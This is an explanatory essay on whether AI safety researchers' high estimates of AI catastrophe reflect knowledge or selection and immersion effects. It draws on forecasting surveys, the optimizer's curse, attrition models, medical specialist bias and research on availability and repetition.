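# Selection and Immersion Effects in Expert Opinion on AI Risk

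## What does the worry about selection and immersion claim?

AI safety researchers, whose main work is to understand or reduce AI risk, rate that risk far higher than other informed people do. AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of people who worked on the long-term dangers of AI, drew 44 replies. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 88 superforecasters, generalists with top records on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%.

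The obvious explanation for the gap is that safety researchers know more than outsiders. They have read the arguments, run the experiments and spent years studying failures that outsiders have never heard of. If this explains the gap, the outsiders are wrong and will come to agree with the researchers as they learn more.

Another explanation is a selection effect, a difference between a group and the wider population that arises from who joins the group, who stays in it and whom it listens to. Hardly anyone builds a career on preventing something they consider negligible, so a field devoted to a danger will mostly attract people who already feared it. Selection continues through attrition. When people who lose the shared belief quit, the average strength of belief among those who stay goes up. Suppose five of ten researchers put the risk at 40% and the other five put it at 10%, for an average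 of 25%. If four of the less worried five leave, the average of the remaining six is 35%, though nobody has changed their mind.

The last explanation is an immersion effect, a change in belief that comes from working on a subject for a long time and living among others who work on it, and that goes beyond what the evidence learned along the way justifies. A researcher who grows more worried after a well-run experiment has learned something. The immersion effect is any further shift that would have happened without the experiment, because colleagues all take the danger for granted or because thinking about a scenario every working day makes it easier to picture.

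All three produce the same survey result. The problem is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is a probability. On this scale independent pieces of evidence add up: with logarithms to base ten, anything that multiplies the odds by ten adds 1, wherever a person started. A probability of 30% comes to about −0.37 and a probability of 0.38% to about −2.42. Taking the two medians at face value for the moment, the gap between them is 2.05, a factor of roughly 110 in the odds. As a simple model,

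gap = knowledge + selection + immersion.

That is one equation with three unknowns. Knowledge could account for the whole 2.05, or selection could account for 1.5 and immersion for the rest. A term can also be negative. For example, the researchers may have started 2.5 above everyone else, and studying has since lowered their worry by 0.45. Polling ten times as many people would give a more precise estimate of the 2.05 but wouldn't show how much each term contributes.

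Someone who reads the arguments at nineteen, finds them convincing and joins the field at twenty-two counts towards selection, because the belief came before the job. The belief may still rest on good reasons, so evidence of selection is not by itself evidence of error. How far selection should count against what the researchers say is a separate question.

### What the numbers measure, and whose they are

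P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In practice, people use it for several different quantities. Participants in the discussion at *Taboo P(doom)* complain that people use it both for the probability that a bad outcome will happen and for the probability that one is already inevitable. The term also covers both extinction and the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which can be interpreted broadly. Such a loss would include a pandemic that leaves civilisation permanently unable to regain its present technology and, on some readings, a future in which humanity flourishes across one galaxy when it might have had many.

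These distinctions change the estimates a lot, even for one person. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has given three probabilities that could each be taken as his p(doom): 15% that humans build AI systems that take over, 22% that there is an AI takeover of any kind, and 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. MichaelA (2020) set out to collect such figures in *Database of existential risk estimates*, and in a comment that year listed two from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI this century, and 20% for one when the transition to advanced AI happens. These are consistent, because the higher figure assumes that the transition happens, while the lower one allows for the possibility that it doesn't happen this century. Comparing one person's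 conditional estimate with another's unconditional one can therefore suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. Estimates from different years are also hard to compare, because people who gave numbers in 2008 and 2023 had seen AI do very different things.

The two medians at the top of this section are not directly comparable, because the safety researchers were asked about any drastic loss of value, with no deadline, while the superforecasters were asked about extinction by 2100. Some of the 2.05 gap comes from this difference in wording, and only surveys that ask both groups the same question can show how much. *Forecasting thread existential risk* tried to fix the wording problem by inviting people to enter their forecasts in a common format under a common definition. This doesn't fix the sampling problem, since the people who respond to a thread about existential catastrophe are volunteers.

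The other thing to keep straight is who answered. Five groups come up again and again, and the word "expert" can slide between most of them:

- AI safety researchers, as defined above.
- Machine-learning researchers at large, who study or build systems that learn from data. Most of them do not work on catastrophic risk.
- AI developers, whose main work is to make AI systems more capable or to sell them.
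- Superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy, though on questions that resolve within months or a few years.
- The general public.

The groups overlap, since OpenAI and DeepMind employ both developers and safety researchers. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* objected to citing a survey of safety-minded staff at the two companies without a caveat about selection. The commenter pointed out that most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but nobody should conclude from this that most philosophers are. The comparison is a good one, and it gives reasons both to trust specialists and to doubt them. Philosophers of religion know more about the arguments for God than other philosophers do, but very often they already believed in God before they began studying the field.

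### Early statements of the worry

The suspicion is older than most of the surveys. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a conference on global catastrophic risks and surveyed the participants. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported median estimates of 19% for human extinction before 2100 from all causes and 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI. They cautioned readers about the results because they had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and because several biases could have affected the estimates. One was unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total when a broad possibility is split into its parts. They did not list the most obvious problem, that people who attend a conference on global catastrophe may be more worried about it than other experts are.

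Tim Tyler, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, supplied it two years later in the thread under *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), a post by a user called XiXiDu about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. XiXiDu had noticed an early form of the gap and asked why many clever people who knew the relevant subjects, including the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the economist Robin Hanson, did not seem nearly as alarmed as the average LessWrong member. When someone in the thread cited the Oxford medians, Tyler replied that they came from people who thought such risks important enough to attend a conference on them, "a self-selected sample of those with high estimates of p(DOOM)".

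Carl Shulman replied that most of the attendees worked on asteroids, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, astrophysics or cost-benefit analysis rather than AI, yet their median for AI was still more than a quarter of their median for all risks combined. This partly answers Tyler's objection. A conference on catastrophe in general selects for people who worry about catastrophe in general, so the objection applies more strongly to the overall 19% than to AI's share of it. A user called Rain suggested that knowledge might explain the estimates. Perhaps most people dismiss the subject without examining it, estimates rise the more one looks into it, and the people at the conference had the most facts. By 2010, then, both selection and knowledge had been proposed as explanations for the same number, and nobody in the exchange had any means of deciding between them.

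Elsewhere on the forum, Tyler argued that organisations warning of doom form among the people with the highest estimates and raise money in proportion to how probable doom appears, so they have a motive to keep the estimate high. This adds a charge of self-interest to the one of selection. The two are different, since a field can be heavily self-selected without anyone in it profiting from alarm. The early threads often mixed them together, along with complaints about one particular charity, whose conduct has no bearing on the sampling problem. *Other Existential Risks* (2010), a follow-up to XiXiDu's post, criticised the charity, but in 2014 its writer added a note that the criticisms no longer applied because the charity had changed a great deal.

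MichaelA gave the fullest early statement of the worry in 2020, in the same comment that listed Ord's figures. He thought the strongest bias in published estimates was probably selection in who makes them. People who consider the danger small rarely bother to work out a number. If they did, few would listen, because they do not look like experts and have not spent much time on the subject. They have not spent much time on it because they consider the danger small. As a result, the audience chooses whom to hear partly by what they are going to say.

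Another participant had said that he paid attention only to people who had shown they could reason seriously about weird futures, and that he could think of hardly any who put the risk under 10%. MichaelA thought this habit was understandable but made the sample worse. He wrote that he had never shown he could reason seriously about tax policy, because he thought his time was better spent on the long-term future. Someone convinced that tax policy was the overwhelming issue could dismiss him on the same grounds.

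He would still give more weight to people who had studied existential risk than to people who had not, and he saw no need for a massive correction. But he expected their estimates to be higher than those of an equally clever and well-informed group not pre-selected for worry. He was less sure about the effect of social pressure. Someone whose audience is other worried people may give a high number to please them, while someone close to academia or government may lower theirs to avoid sounding mad. He also warned about echo chambers, which is about as close as these early discussions came to naming immersion.

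The 2021 survey revived the argument. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* found the answers puzzlingly high and suspected that people with high estimates were overrepresented among those who replied, or that something had pushed respondents' estimates up. The man who ran the survey, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had suggested that respondents might have known his views and shifted their answers towards them. Selection can therefore affect who within the group answers a survey, in addition to any effect it has on who joins the group.

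### What would tell the explanations apart

Four kinds of evidence would help, and the explanations make different predictions about each.

| Evidence | Knowledge | Selection | Immersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before entry | Close to those of other informed people | Already high | Close to those of other informed people |
| Beliefs after years of work | Follow the evidence, up or down | Roughly flat for each person | Climb with time in the field, whatever the evidence |
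| Beliefs of people who leave | Stay near those of former colleagues | Lower than colleagues' before they left | Sink back after they leave |
| Beliefs of outsiders who study the subject | Move towards the researchers' | Hardly move | Hardly move, unless the outsiders also join the community |

The first row isolates selection and provides no evidence about the other two effects, which both begin with a newcomer who holds ordinary views. It also requires answers recorded when researchers enter the field, because a researcher who looks back after ten years may wrongly remember having always been worried.

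Knowledge and immersion are especially hard to separate, because both can raise a person's estimate over the years. Comparing veterans with newcomers doesn't separate them. If the veterans are more worried, they may have learned more about the risk or absorbed their colleagues' views, or their calmer contemporaries may have left, as in the example of the ten researchers above. Only a study that follows the same individuals can rule out attrition. Even then, someone has to judge how much of each person's change was justified by the evidence of those years, and people who disagree about AI risk will disagree about that too.

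Departures from the field are informative but hard to interpret. Some people leave because they no longer believe in the danger. Others leave for money, from exhaustion, or because they have come to think catastrophe is so probable that the work is pointless. Departures of this last kind would lower the field's average estimate of the risk.

Paying outsiders to study the subject seems to be the cleanest test because it breaks the link between being worried and being well informed, but somebody still has to choose what they read. A field full of worried people has probably spent more time looking for arguments that AI is dangerous than for arguments that it isn't. Outsiders who become alarmed after reading that literature may therefore be responding to the evidence or to a lopsided sample of it, and those who don't may have found the arguments weak or may just be stubborn.

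### Three judgements that get run together

"They overrate their field" can mean that researchers overrate how much the field matters, how probable the danger is, or how much their own work helps. Someone can easily hold one of these views without the others, and the 2010 thread has examples. By one commenter's account, Hanson put the chance of an AI rapidly outgrowing human control and destroying the world at about 1%, but still thought the problem important enough to make precautions reasonable, because even a 1% chance of losing the whole world is a serious risk. Rain supported the Singularity Institute and thought AI the most dangerous of the threats on the list, but also thought the institute would very probably fail. MichaelA was devoting his career to the long-term future and wanted far more people to work on existential risk, but suspected that the published probabilities were too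 high.

A person can be wrong about one of these and right about the others. A safety researcher might estimate the danger sensibly but overestimate how much her next paper will reduce it. Selection may also affect some of these beliefs more than others. Someone choosing a career has to think the problem is worth working on, and when human extinction is at stake, a 1% probability may be enough. So even if the members of a profession overrate its importance, they don't necessarily overrate the probability of the events they study.

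## Do people who choose a field overrate its importance?

People who choose a field probably do overrate its importance on average, even without vanity or carelessness. Anyone who compares several fields and joins the one that looks most important will tend to pick one whose importance they have overestimated. However, evidence from other professions often suggests that people underrate the dangers they study.

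### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Decision analysts call the effect the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described an executive whose analysts recommend an investment with a large expected profit. She finds no fault in the analysis but is still sceptical, and Smith and Winkler showed that she has good reason to be.

Their simplest example has three options that are all worth nothing. An analyst estimates the value of each, with an error that is as likely to be positive as negative and has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest favors options with lucky errors, since only errors make one worthless option look better than another. With thirty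 options, the average disappointment grows to about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). Builders who bid for a contract face the same problem in reverse, because the lowest bid wins and often comes from the builder who most underestimated the costs.

The curse weakens when the options really differ in value, but less than Smith and Winkler (2006) reported, because their simulation was faulty. In the corrected results (Smith and Winkler, 2007), when the options' true values are spaced 1 apart, the size of a typical error, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates its value by 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported. So a person can be right about which field matters most and still considerably overestimate how much it matters.

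Choosing a career fits the same pattern. Suppose someone compares five fields. The true importance of each comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so most fields are middling and a few matter a great deal. The person estimates each field's importance with an independent error, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and joins the field with the highest estimate.

The estimates vary more than the fields' true importance does, because they contain both real differences and errors. Their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of five draws from a standard bell curve is 1.16 on average, so the expected estimate for the chosen field is 1.16 × 1.41, or about 1.64. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences, so the field's expected true importance is half of 1.64, or 0.82.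 That is better than a field picked at random, which would score 0 on average, but the person thinks their field is twice as far above average as it is.

They also underrate the fields they turned down. The five estimates average zero, so their estimates of the four rejected fields average −0.41, while the true average for those fields is −0.21. Someone who joins a field therefore overrates it by 0.82 on average, and someone who considered it but went elsewhere underrates it by 0.21. These errors cancel out across everyone who considered the field, so the smaller the share who joined, the closer the average estimate among those who turned it down is to the truth. Asking a hundred insiders instead of one doesn't correct the overestimate, because the same selection process applies to all of them.

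This assumes that the outsiders looked as carefully as the insiders did, and that the insiders have learned nothing since. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold, and if either fails, the insiders' views should be discounted somewhat less.

### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink every estimate towards the average before trusting it:

corrected estimate = average + α × (raw estimate − average)

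Here α is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences, σ²(true) / (σ²(true) + σ²(error)). In the career example α is 1/2, so the 1.64 shrinks to 0.82, which is right on average.

Few people shrink their estimates when they choose a career, partly because it often makes no difference to the choice. If a person judges all five fields with the same accuracy, shrinking leaves them in the same order, so someone who only wants to know which to join can skip it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the optimizer may be making good decisions but misjudges how well they will turn out.

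The other reason is that α is very hard to know. A company that runs many experiments can learn from its own records how much promising results tend to shrink. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a correction of this kind at Meta and reported that it reduced bias more than existing methods. But a person picks a career once or twice, often at about twenty, and never learns how important the fields they turned down really were. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post liked the argument but had no idea what starting assumption to use.

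Shrinking does change the choice when someone knows much less about some options than others. Another commenter on the post imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each with an estimate of its contents on the lid. The first estimate is 50 and is almost exactly right. The other nine have large random errors, and the highest is 60. Each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the estimates picks the wrong box.

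The same thing can happen with fields of work. Suppose we estimate the importance of a well-understood field at 1.5, with the same typical error of 1 as before, and that of a speculative field at 3, with a typical error of 2. The first estimate shrinks by half, to 0.75. The second has an α of 1/5, so it shrinks to 0.6. The speculative field should therefore rank second, even though its initial estimate was twice as high.

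Work on AI risk is plainly on the speculative side. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worried that the value of AI safety research is far more uncertain than the short-term benefit of giving people cash, and that comparing the two might produce predictably wrong choices. Muehlhauser had used a similar example, in which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell looks at an analysis that gives AI-risk work an astronomical expected value, and concluded that some scepticism was justified. Muehlhauser became executive director of the Singularity Institute later that year, so he was not a hostile outsider.

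However, the amount of shrinkage depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences, so large errors do little harm if the differences are larger still. With a typical error of 2 and real differences of 4, α is 0.8, and correcting for the curse shrinks an estimate by only a fifth. People who think some causes matter thousands of times more than others can accept the mathematics and hardly change their estimates. But their belief that causes differ so much is itself an estimate, and it probably helped them choose what to work on.

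### Overrating one's own chances

Smith and Winkler's analyst can fix the problem by accounting for a known amount of error. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, looked at people who have no such error to account for. They start with different beliefs about which actions will succeed, reason correctly from those beliefs, and each choose the action they think most likely to work, but on average they still overestimate their chances of success.

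For example, suppose five research projects each have a true 30% chance of success. Each researcher judges each project independently and is equally likely to put its chance at 20% or 40%. Averaged over all researchers and projects, these estimates are correct. But each researcher works on the project they rate highest, and the chance that they rate at least one of the five at 40% is 31 in 32. On average, researchers therefore give their own project a 39% chance of success.

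The same mechanism leads people in Van den Steen's model to expect to do better than others, to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside causes, and to think their estimates are more precise than they are. Someone whose project fails tends to blame the funding or the timing, so they learn less from the failure than they should. Each person thinks the others are overconfident and sees nothing wrong with their own judgment.

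The model's weak point is its assumption that people keep their different starting beliefs even when they know that others disagree. A researcher who noticed that four equally able colleagues rated her project at 20% might reasonably lower her own rating, and if everyone did this, most of the effect would disappear. Scientists don't usually defer to each other that much, so the model describes their behaviour fairly well, but whether that behaviour is fully rational is more debatable.

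The optimizer's curse can therefore make people overrate how much their field matters, and Van den Steen's mechanism can make them overrate how much their own work will help. But neither gives a reason to think they overrate the probability of a disaster, unless they chose the field because of their beliefs about that probability.

### When people join because they are worried

Suppose that people's beliefs about some danger, in natural log-odds, follow a bell curve with mean −4 and standard deviation 1.5. The mean corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, and about two thirds of people put the probability between 0.4% and 7.6%. Suppose also that only those who put it above 10% go to work on the danger.

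A probability of 10% is a log-odds of −2.20, which is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. About 11.5% of people are above that threshold. Their mean log-odds are −1.47, a probability of about 19%, while the mean for everyone else corresponds to 1.3%. In a survey, specialists would give the danger odds about 17 times as high as non-specialists would, even though nobody had learned anything or changed their mind.

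That is a difference of 1.24 in the base-ten units used earlier for the gap between safety researchers and superforecasters, which was measured at 2.05. Selection of this strength would account for about 60% of that gap. The inputs are invented, so this doesn't estimate the real share, but it does show that a fairly ordinary spread of opinion and a plausible entry rule are enough to produce a very large gap.

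The result depends heavily on the entry rule, meaning how worried a person has to be before the work seems worth doing. If people will join once they put the probability of harm at 1%, as they might when human extinction is at stake, about 65% of the population qualifies, and the mean belief of those who qualify is only 4.1%. Hardly anyone goes into such work, but most people stay out for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as having no aptitude for it or already having a job they like. Selection for those reasons doesn't change the average belief. A field whose members join over small probabilities of enormous harm therefore has less selection on probability than its critics tend to assume.

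The example also doesn't show who is right, because the numbers would be the same whether the entrants were more anxious by temperament or had come across good arguments that the others hadn't.

### Leaving, hiring and being quoted

Attrition can shift the average further after people join. If the least worried quarter of the entrants in the example give up and leave, the mean belief of those who stay rises from 19% to 22%. If the least worried half leave, it rises to 27%. These increases are small compared with the jump from 1.8% to 19% at entry, so a field would need to lose a great many doubters before attrition mattered as much as recruitment. Departures among the most worried matter even less. If everyone above 50% despairs and quits, the mean falls only to 18%, because so few entrants held beliefs that high.

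The best-known account of attrition is *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute and is among the people most alarmed about AI. Yudkowsky argued that when a group suffers a shock, such as a failed prediction or a scandal, the moderates leave first, which makes the remaining group more fervent on average. He compared this to how experimenters cool a trapped gas by letting the fastest atoms escape. Those atoms carry away more than their share of the energy, so the average energy of the remaining gas falls.

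In the second stage of Yudkowsky's account, after the moderates have left, the undecided hear arguments from only one side and the remaining members encourage each other. This is immersion rather than selection, because people are changing their minds. Attrition can happen without immersion but often leads to it.

His examples are only suggestive. When the novelist Ayn Rand's affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden came out, many of her followers left with Branden, and the institute named after her is reportedly more fanatical than the original circle was. On a mailing list he belonged to, a few members insulted the libertarians until most of them quit or stopped posting, and the list's politics moved to the left. He also drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter about a small group near Chicago who expected a flood in December 1954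 and a rescue by flying saucers. The book reports that the believers became more eager to spread their beliefs after the saucers failed to arrive.

That last example has not held up well. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, concluded from newly unsealed archives that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date of the flood, and that it gave up its belief soon afterwards and dissolved. The leader recanted. Kelly also found that researchers who studied other failed prophecies had mostly seen groups lose members or enthusiasm. Some scholars of new religions still hold that many groups survive such failures, but Kelly objects that surviving groups are much easier to find and study than those that have disappeared. He found that two of the five groups listed as survivors in one influential review had fallen apart immediately.

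When doubters leave a group, the average conviction of those who remain can rise, whether or not that happened in the saucer group. But Kelly's findings count against the idea that a shock usually leaves a hard core behind, since sometimes everyone leaves. They also point to another selection effect, because people who ask whether groups harden mostly look at groups that still exist.

Employers and funders also select who works in a field. An organisation that works on a danger will usually ask applicants why the work matters, and is unlikely to hire someone who says it probably doesn't. This is sensible, because committed staff tend to work harder. Funders face the optimizer's curse directly, because one who reads thirty proposals and backs the most impressive will tend to pick those whose promise they have overestimated. They may then be disappointed even if all the applicants were honest.

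Journalists also select which experts to quote. If a journalist calls five of the entrants in the example and quotes the most worried one, the quoted figure will be above 32% half of the time, although the mean is 19% for the field and 1.8% for the public. A journalist who wants to show a dispute will also quote the most dismissive person available, so this kind of selection exaggerates disagreement in both directions.

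Long arguments also filter people. Suppose the case for taking a danger seriously has five steps, and each step persuades 80% of those still listening. Only about a third of the audience accepts the whole argument. Those people will see that critics object to different steps, and that four in five people who considered any given step accepted it. Each critic therefore looks to them like an isolated crank, even though two thirds of the audience rejected one step or another. The conclusion may still be true, but the fact that nearly everyone who knows the whole argument believes it is weak evidence.

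### Doctors and grant reviewers

Prostate cancer gives an unusually clear test outside AI, because urologists and radiation oncologists offer competing treatments for it (surgery and radiation, respectively). In 1998, Fowler and colleagues sent a questionnaire to random samples of both specialties in the United States for *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000). They got replies from 504 urologists (a response rate of 64%) and 559 radiation oncologists (76%).

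For men with a moderately aggressive tumour that had not spread and more than ten years to live, 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiation were equally good. For most grades of tumour, each specialty was significantly more likely to recommend its own treatment than the other one. The two specialties can't both be right about the same patients, so at least one was overrating its own treatment.

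The two groups disagreed about which treatment was better, but they gave patients similar estimates of the risk of complications from each. This fits the theory above, in which people overrate the value of what they chose without necessarily misjudging the probabilities. Neither specialty showed much support for watchful waiting, which means monitoring the cancer without treating it at first. Comparing two groups of specialists can't reveal a bias they share, and people who treat cancer for a living may share a bias towards treating it.

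Doctors might answer a questionnaire differently from how they advise real patients. *Two specialists, two recommendations* deals with this by looking at 108 patients who each saw both a urologist and a radiation oncologist. Surgery made up 79% of the urologists' recommendations, and radiation 68% of the radiation oncologists'. The two doctors agreed for only 33 patients (31%). When they disagreed, the urologist more often favoured surgery and the radiation oncologist more often called the two treatments equally appropriate, much as in Fowler's survey. *Specialty bias in treatment recommendations and quality of life*, a later survey mailed to 1,366 American specialists, again found urologists more likely to recommend surgery, at every level of risk.

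ecancer's *Prostate cancer treatment choices vary based on type of specialist consulted* adds a comparison with doctors who offer neither treatment. Among patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, men who also saw a primary care clinician were more likely to end up with watchful waiting, whatever their age, their other illnesses or the specialists they had seen. It's possible that men who wanted to avoid treatment were more likely to visit their family doctor in the first place. In that case the patients would be doing some of the selecting.

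Specialists favour their own treatment, in surveys and in practice, but the evidence doesn't show why. People who already believed in surgery may have become surgeons, or years of operating may have convinced them. Surgeons also earn money from surgery and see their own successes first-hand. Only studies that follow doctors over time could separate these explanations.

Research on grant reviewers suggests that closeness to a subject brings knowledge as well as bias. Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied how committees at the US National Institutes of Health judged applications for research money. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so she compared applicants who had the same number of reviewers from their own area but different numbers of permanent ones. She assessed the committees' choices by the research that came out of the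 applications. Reviewers from an applicant's own area favoured the application more than its quality warranted, but they were also better at telling good applications from bad ones. Their knowledge slightly outweighed their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could have made the decisions worse.

Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found a bias in the opposite direction in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. Grant reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The researchers ran a grant competition at a leading research university, randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, and analysed 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs.

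The two results can be reconciled. A reviewer may want more money for her field and still be the first to spot the flaws in a particular proposal. The reviewers in Boudreau's experiment had also chosen their field but were randomly assigned their proposals, so the optimizer's curse would not lead them to overrate those proposals. People are most likely to overrate something when they have chosen it themselves. Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to cause overrating, and sometimes reduces it.

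### When the subject is a danger

Experts on dangerous things are often less frightened of them than other people are, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply overrated whatever they study. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic (1992) surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and members of the public about the risks of chemicals. The two groups differed widely, and the public was more inclined to see chemicals as dangerous. Among the toxicologists, those who worked in industry took a more benign view of chemicals than those who worked in universities or government.

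The comparison among toxicologists is more useful here. The public may fear chemicals more than toxicologists do because it doesn't know that a tiny dose of a poison is often harmless. But that difference in knowledge can hardly explain why some professional toxicologists are calmer than others. The employer seems to matter, though the survey can't show whether industry attracts calmer toxicologists or makes them calmer.

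In *Risk Perception by the Public and by Experts* (1999), the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg discussed a similar pattern he had found for nuclear waste. Experts in the field rated its risks much lower than the public did. Again, they may have been right, but selection would produce the same result. Someone who thinks nuclear waste can never be buried safely is more likely to campaign against a burial site than to spend thirty years designing one.

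The model of entry used above also illustrates this. Suppose the population is the same, with a mean belief of 1.8%, but people join an industry only if they put the danger below 1%. About 35% of the population qualifies, and their mean belief corresponds to 0.4%. The people who join to fight the danger average 19%. The same population, with the same evidence, has produced two groups of specialists whose odds differ by a factor of about 60, and each group can point out that the other is self-selected. AI developers may be in the same position as the industrial toxicologists.

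Nuclear-waste experts are calm even though their job is to prevent harm, which complicates any attempt to sort professions into those that cause a danger and those that prevent it. The belief that makes the job worth doing seems to be what matters. A waste engineer needs to believe that the danger is manageable, while someone who leaves a good career to warn about a neglected danger needs to believe that it is serious. Most AI safety researchers need some of both beliefs, because there is little point in working on a problem that is negligible or hopeless. But few people in the example started out thinking the problem was close to hopeless, so selection should still raise the researchers' estimates overall.

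A modified version of the claim holds up: people tend to overrate the value of what they have chosen, and their estimates of danger lean towards whatever belief made the choice attractive. AI safety researchers' estimates therefore lean upward, but toxicologists and waste engineers are poor guides to how far, because neither profession consists mainly of people who joined to raise an alarm.

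## Does long immersion in a subject change what people believe?

Years of work on a subject usually change what people believe about it, often because they have learned something. Psychologists have also found that attention, repetition and the company people keep can shift a belief without new evidence. Most of those shifts were modest, experimenters usually measured them within the hour, and nobody has tracked one over a career. In economics and the philosophy of religion, where researchers have tried to separate selection from immersion, selection seems to have the larger effect.

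### Thinking about one thing all day

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In an experiment they published in 1973, students listened to a list of 39 names. Some heard the names of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard those of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. The students remembered more of the famous names, and 80 out of 99 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names made up most of the list.

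An AI safety researcher can easily recall dozens of ways an AI system could go wrong, so catastrophe may seem more probable to her than it should. The closest experiment to her situation is probably John Carroll's from 1978. He asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election, and those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

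The evidence for availability has held up fairly well, though the effect is weaker than it first looked. In a popular test, people list either a few or many examples of something. A long list is harder to produce, so it should make the thing seem rarer. Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson pooled 263 such studies in 2018 and found a medium-sized effect. They estimated that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, had inflated the effect by up to a third, and that the feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of it.

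Ease of recall can also make people calmer. A toxicologist who has handled solvents for twenty years without an accident has thousands of uneventful days to remember. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004 that people who learn the odds by sampling outcomes one at a time tend to choose as if rare events were rarer than they are, partly because a small sample often contains none. Long experience with a technology that works could therefore lower people's estimates of its danger, even though immersion in accounts of disaster raises them.

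Attention affects how much something seems to matter as well as how probable it seems. In 1998 David Schkade and Kahneman asked nearly 2,000 students in the American Midwest and southern California how satisfied they were with their lives, or how satisfied someone like them would be in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. When comparing the regions, they thought about the weather, which differs a lot, and gave it far more weight than it has in daily life. Schkade and Kahneman called this a focusing illusion.

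The size of the focusing illusion depends on how researchers test for it. Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz found in 1988 that students' happiness had almost no correlation with how often they went on dates (−0.12) if the happiness question came first, but a strong one (0.66) if the dating question did. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled the later studies in 2005 and found that such order effects were mostly small. The illusion also concerns importance, so it should make researchers overrate how much their subject matters rather than how probable a disaster is. It seems to arise while people are making a comparison, since the Californians lived with the sunshine every day and were no happier for it.

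Repetition has the strongest experimental support of these routes. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements were repeated in every session, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 out of 7, while the ratings of new statements stayed level. Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies in 2010 and estimated the effect at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition increases belief even in statements that contradict what people already know.

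However, the effect of repetition fades with time. In a preregistered 2021 study of 567 people, Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr found that repetition still raised ratings a month later, but by less than on the same day. Each further repetition also adds less. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people some statements up to 27 times and found that the second encounter made the most difference, with smaller increases after that. Someone who has heard 500 times that advanced AI is dangerous is probably no more persuaded by the repetition than she was after 50.

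Simply thinking about something can also make an attitude toward it more extreme. In an experiment by Orin Sadler and Abraham Tesser, which Tesser included in a 1978 review, participants heard a recorded partner who was either pleasant or obnoxious. They then spent a few minutes either thinking about him or doing an unrelated task. Those who thought about the pleasant partner liked him more than the distracted participants did, and those who thought about the obnoxious one liked him less. Tesser proposed that this happens because people come up with new thoughts that fit their first impression and reinterpret whatever doesn't.

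Tesser also found that the effect is stronger when people have a well-developed way of thinking about the subject, as specialists do, and weaker when they can check their thoughts against the thing itself. AI researchers can examine existing systems but not a future system that takes over the world, so the effect may be stronger when they think about catastrophe than when they think about today's failures.

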